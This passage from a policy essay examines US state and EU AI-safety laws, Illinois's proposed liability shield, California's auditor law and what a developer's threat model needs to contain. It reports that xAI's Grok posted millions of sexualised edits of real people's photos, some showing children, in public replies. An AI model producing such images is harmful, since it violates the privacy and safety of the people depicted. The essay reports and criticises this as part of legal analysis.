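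There is a reasonable case for limiting which harms trigger these duties. Fraud, threats and harassment are already crimes, and the police can pursue the person responsible. A statute that required a safety framework for every model that could upset someone would cover almost every chatbot, including those of very small companies. SB 53's findings mention the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but also acknowledge that these companies' models may become dangerous later and need further legislation.

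The argument is weaker when a single product harms so many people, one at a time, that the police can't investigate every case.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. They wanted to see women in bikinis or underwear, or in sexual poses, and Grok often posted the results in public replies. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI had owned X since March 2025, so one company controlled both the model and the website that spread the images.

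The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that it estimated Grok had produced over 11 days. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images overall. The group estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That estimate comes from only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

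The larger estimate has a different weakness. The group counted people in swimwear and didn't examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't determine how many of the people had consented or how many pictures were already sexualised. It is also a long-standing critic of X, which once sued it. But the *New York Times* made its own estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if only one in ten of those was made without consent, that would be 180,000 images.

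xAI's first response was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also meant that anyone who continued the abuse was now a paying customer. In mid-January 2026 the company announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had begun investigating X. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, and the European Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Women depicted in the images also sued xAI in American courts.

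None of this depended on the state laws about catastrophic risk. Under those laws, three million images with no deaths, serious injuries or property damage do not count toward catastrophic risk. xAI could have had an excellent framework under SB 53 and followed it fully while Grok produced the images.

Laws about intimate images apply even when there is only one victim. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement helps victims who find the images, but it applies only after publication.

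From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU AI Act bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented. This moves the duty earlier, to a point when a developer or deployer can act before the image exists.

The ban on intimate images made without consent is much easier to write into a threat model than a general duty to avoid harm, because it specifies a victim and a kind of output. But a model can't detect whether the person depicted has consented, so a developer will probably have to block all intimate images of identifiable people or find a reliable way to check consent.

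### Illinois's proposed liability shield

Some legislators considered limiting victims' right to sue developers that take certain precautions. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, is the clearest example.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, that a model causes or materially enables. As in the other state laws, the harm must involve a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention. The developer wouldn't be liable if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report on the model.

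A merely careless developer would therefore owe its victims nothing, and because of the threshold, it could owe less when more people are hurt. Suppose a developer's carelessness helps someone release a chemical weapon, and each victim loses $1 million. The developer could owe $99 million if 99 people are seriously injured, but nothing if 100 are.

The protocol wouldn't have been hard to write, because the bill required only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, thresholds and safeguards, and set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could also qualify in two more demanding ways, by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, provided it had produced a broadly similar protocol.

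Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates it, since the bill would have left liability in place for intentional harm, reckless harm and smaller harms. The two companies are also rivals with an interest in criticising each other's policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

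The best argument for a liability shield is that liability does little to deter disasters too large for any company to pay for, so a legislature might prevent more harm by requiring good precautions in advance. But SB 3444 would have removed liability for negligence even when the developer could easily pay for the damage. SB 53 also already required the developers it covered to publish much of the same information, without giving them any protection in return.

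The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which contains no such shield, on 6 July.

### Audits as evidence in California

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill in which approved organisations would certify AI systems, and certification might protect a developer from civil liability.

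The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system for the state to recognise expert auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

SB 813 affects liability but does not give developers immunity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of the clause unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The text refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer might therefore cite in its defense an audit that found serious problems, although the victim's lawyer would presumably want the jury to hear about them.

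Unlike the laws on catastrophic risk, this clause has no minimum number of victims, so it could matter in a lawsuit by one person who received threats. A developer may therefore want its auditor to examine its handling of harassment as well as weapons.

Further duties may follow. Mondaq reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to study whether auditors should work inside the leading companies, and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for their models. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state and keep their reports for at least ten years. The aim, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is to ensure that AI companies aren't the only ones evaluating their own technology.

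### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could set aside state AI laws, so a developer may question whether preparing for them is worthwhile. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or a court to act.

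The federal government had used its powers over AI companies through measures such as the export control directive on Fable 5, but in September 2026 it generally favoured voluntary measures. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes company executives meeting Trump to endorse self-regulation while Newsom was deciding on new state laws. Neither Congress nor the courts appear to have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

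The state laws already allow for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a broader arrangement in Illinois that also covers catastrophic risk management and outside audits. The federal requirements would have to be substantially equivalent or stricter, so the work developers do to comply with the state laws would probably still be useful under federal rules.

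### What the threat model has to contain

No single law is the strictest on every point. Illinois has the most demanding audit, and the EU counts the widest range of harms. A developer that operates in all these places could use one threat model if it contained the following:

| What to include | Which law makes it necessary |
| --- | --- |
| Threats from weapons, attacks by unsupervised models and loss of control, with an estimate of how many people one incident could kill or injure and how much property it could destroy | The three state laws |
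| Cyberattacks that people direct, and large-scale manipulation | The EU Code |
| A comparison with what an attacker could do without any language model, and the date of the test | The state laws' exception for public information |
| The developer's own thresholds, the safeguards for each, and who reviews them before release | The state laws; the EU Act also requires the developer to reduce the risk |
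| Risks from models that only the company's staff use, and the security of the weights | All four laws |
| Evidence that staff followed the plan, in a form an outsider can check | Illinois's audit |
| People shown in intimate images, whatever their number | The EU ban |

The team also needs a procedure for incidents, because the deadlines are short. In New York, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The threat model should name a person who can decide whether to report an incident, including on weekends.

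The threat model should also match what the developer tells the public. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer whose own estimate ranges from zero to $200 million a year shouldn't announce that its model adds no risk. The developer can redact trade secrets and dangerous details from published documents, but it has to explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

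A threat model could contain everything in the table and still omit the woman whose former partner sends her threats. Unless the images ban covers what he sends, nothing in the table requires the threat model to include a row for her. The team would have to add one because she could be harmed, and assign someone to check whether the safeguards in it work.
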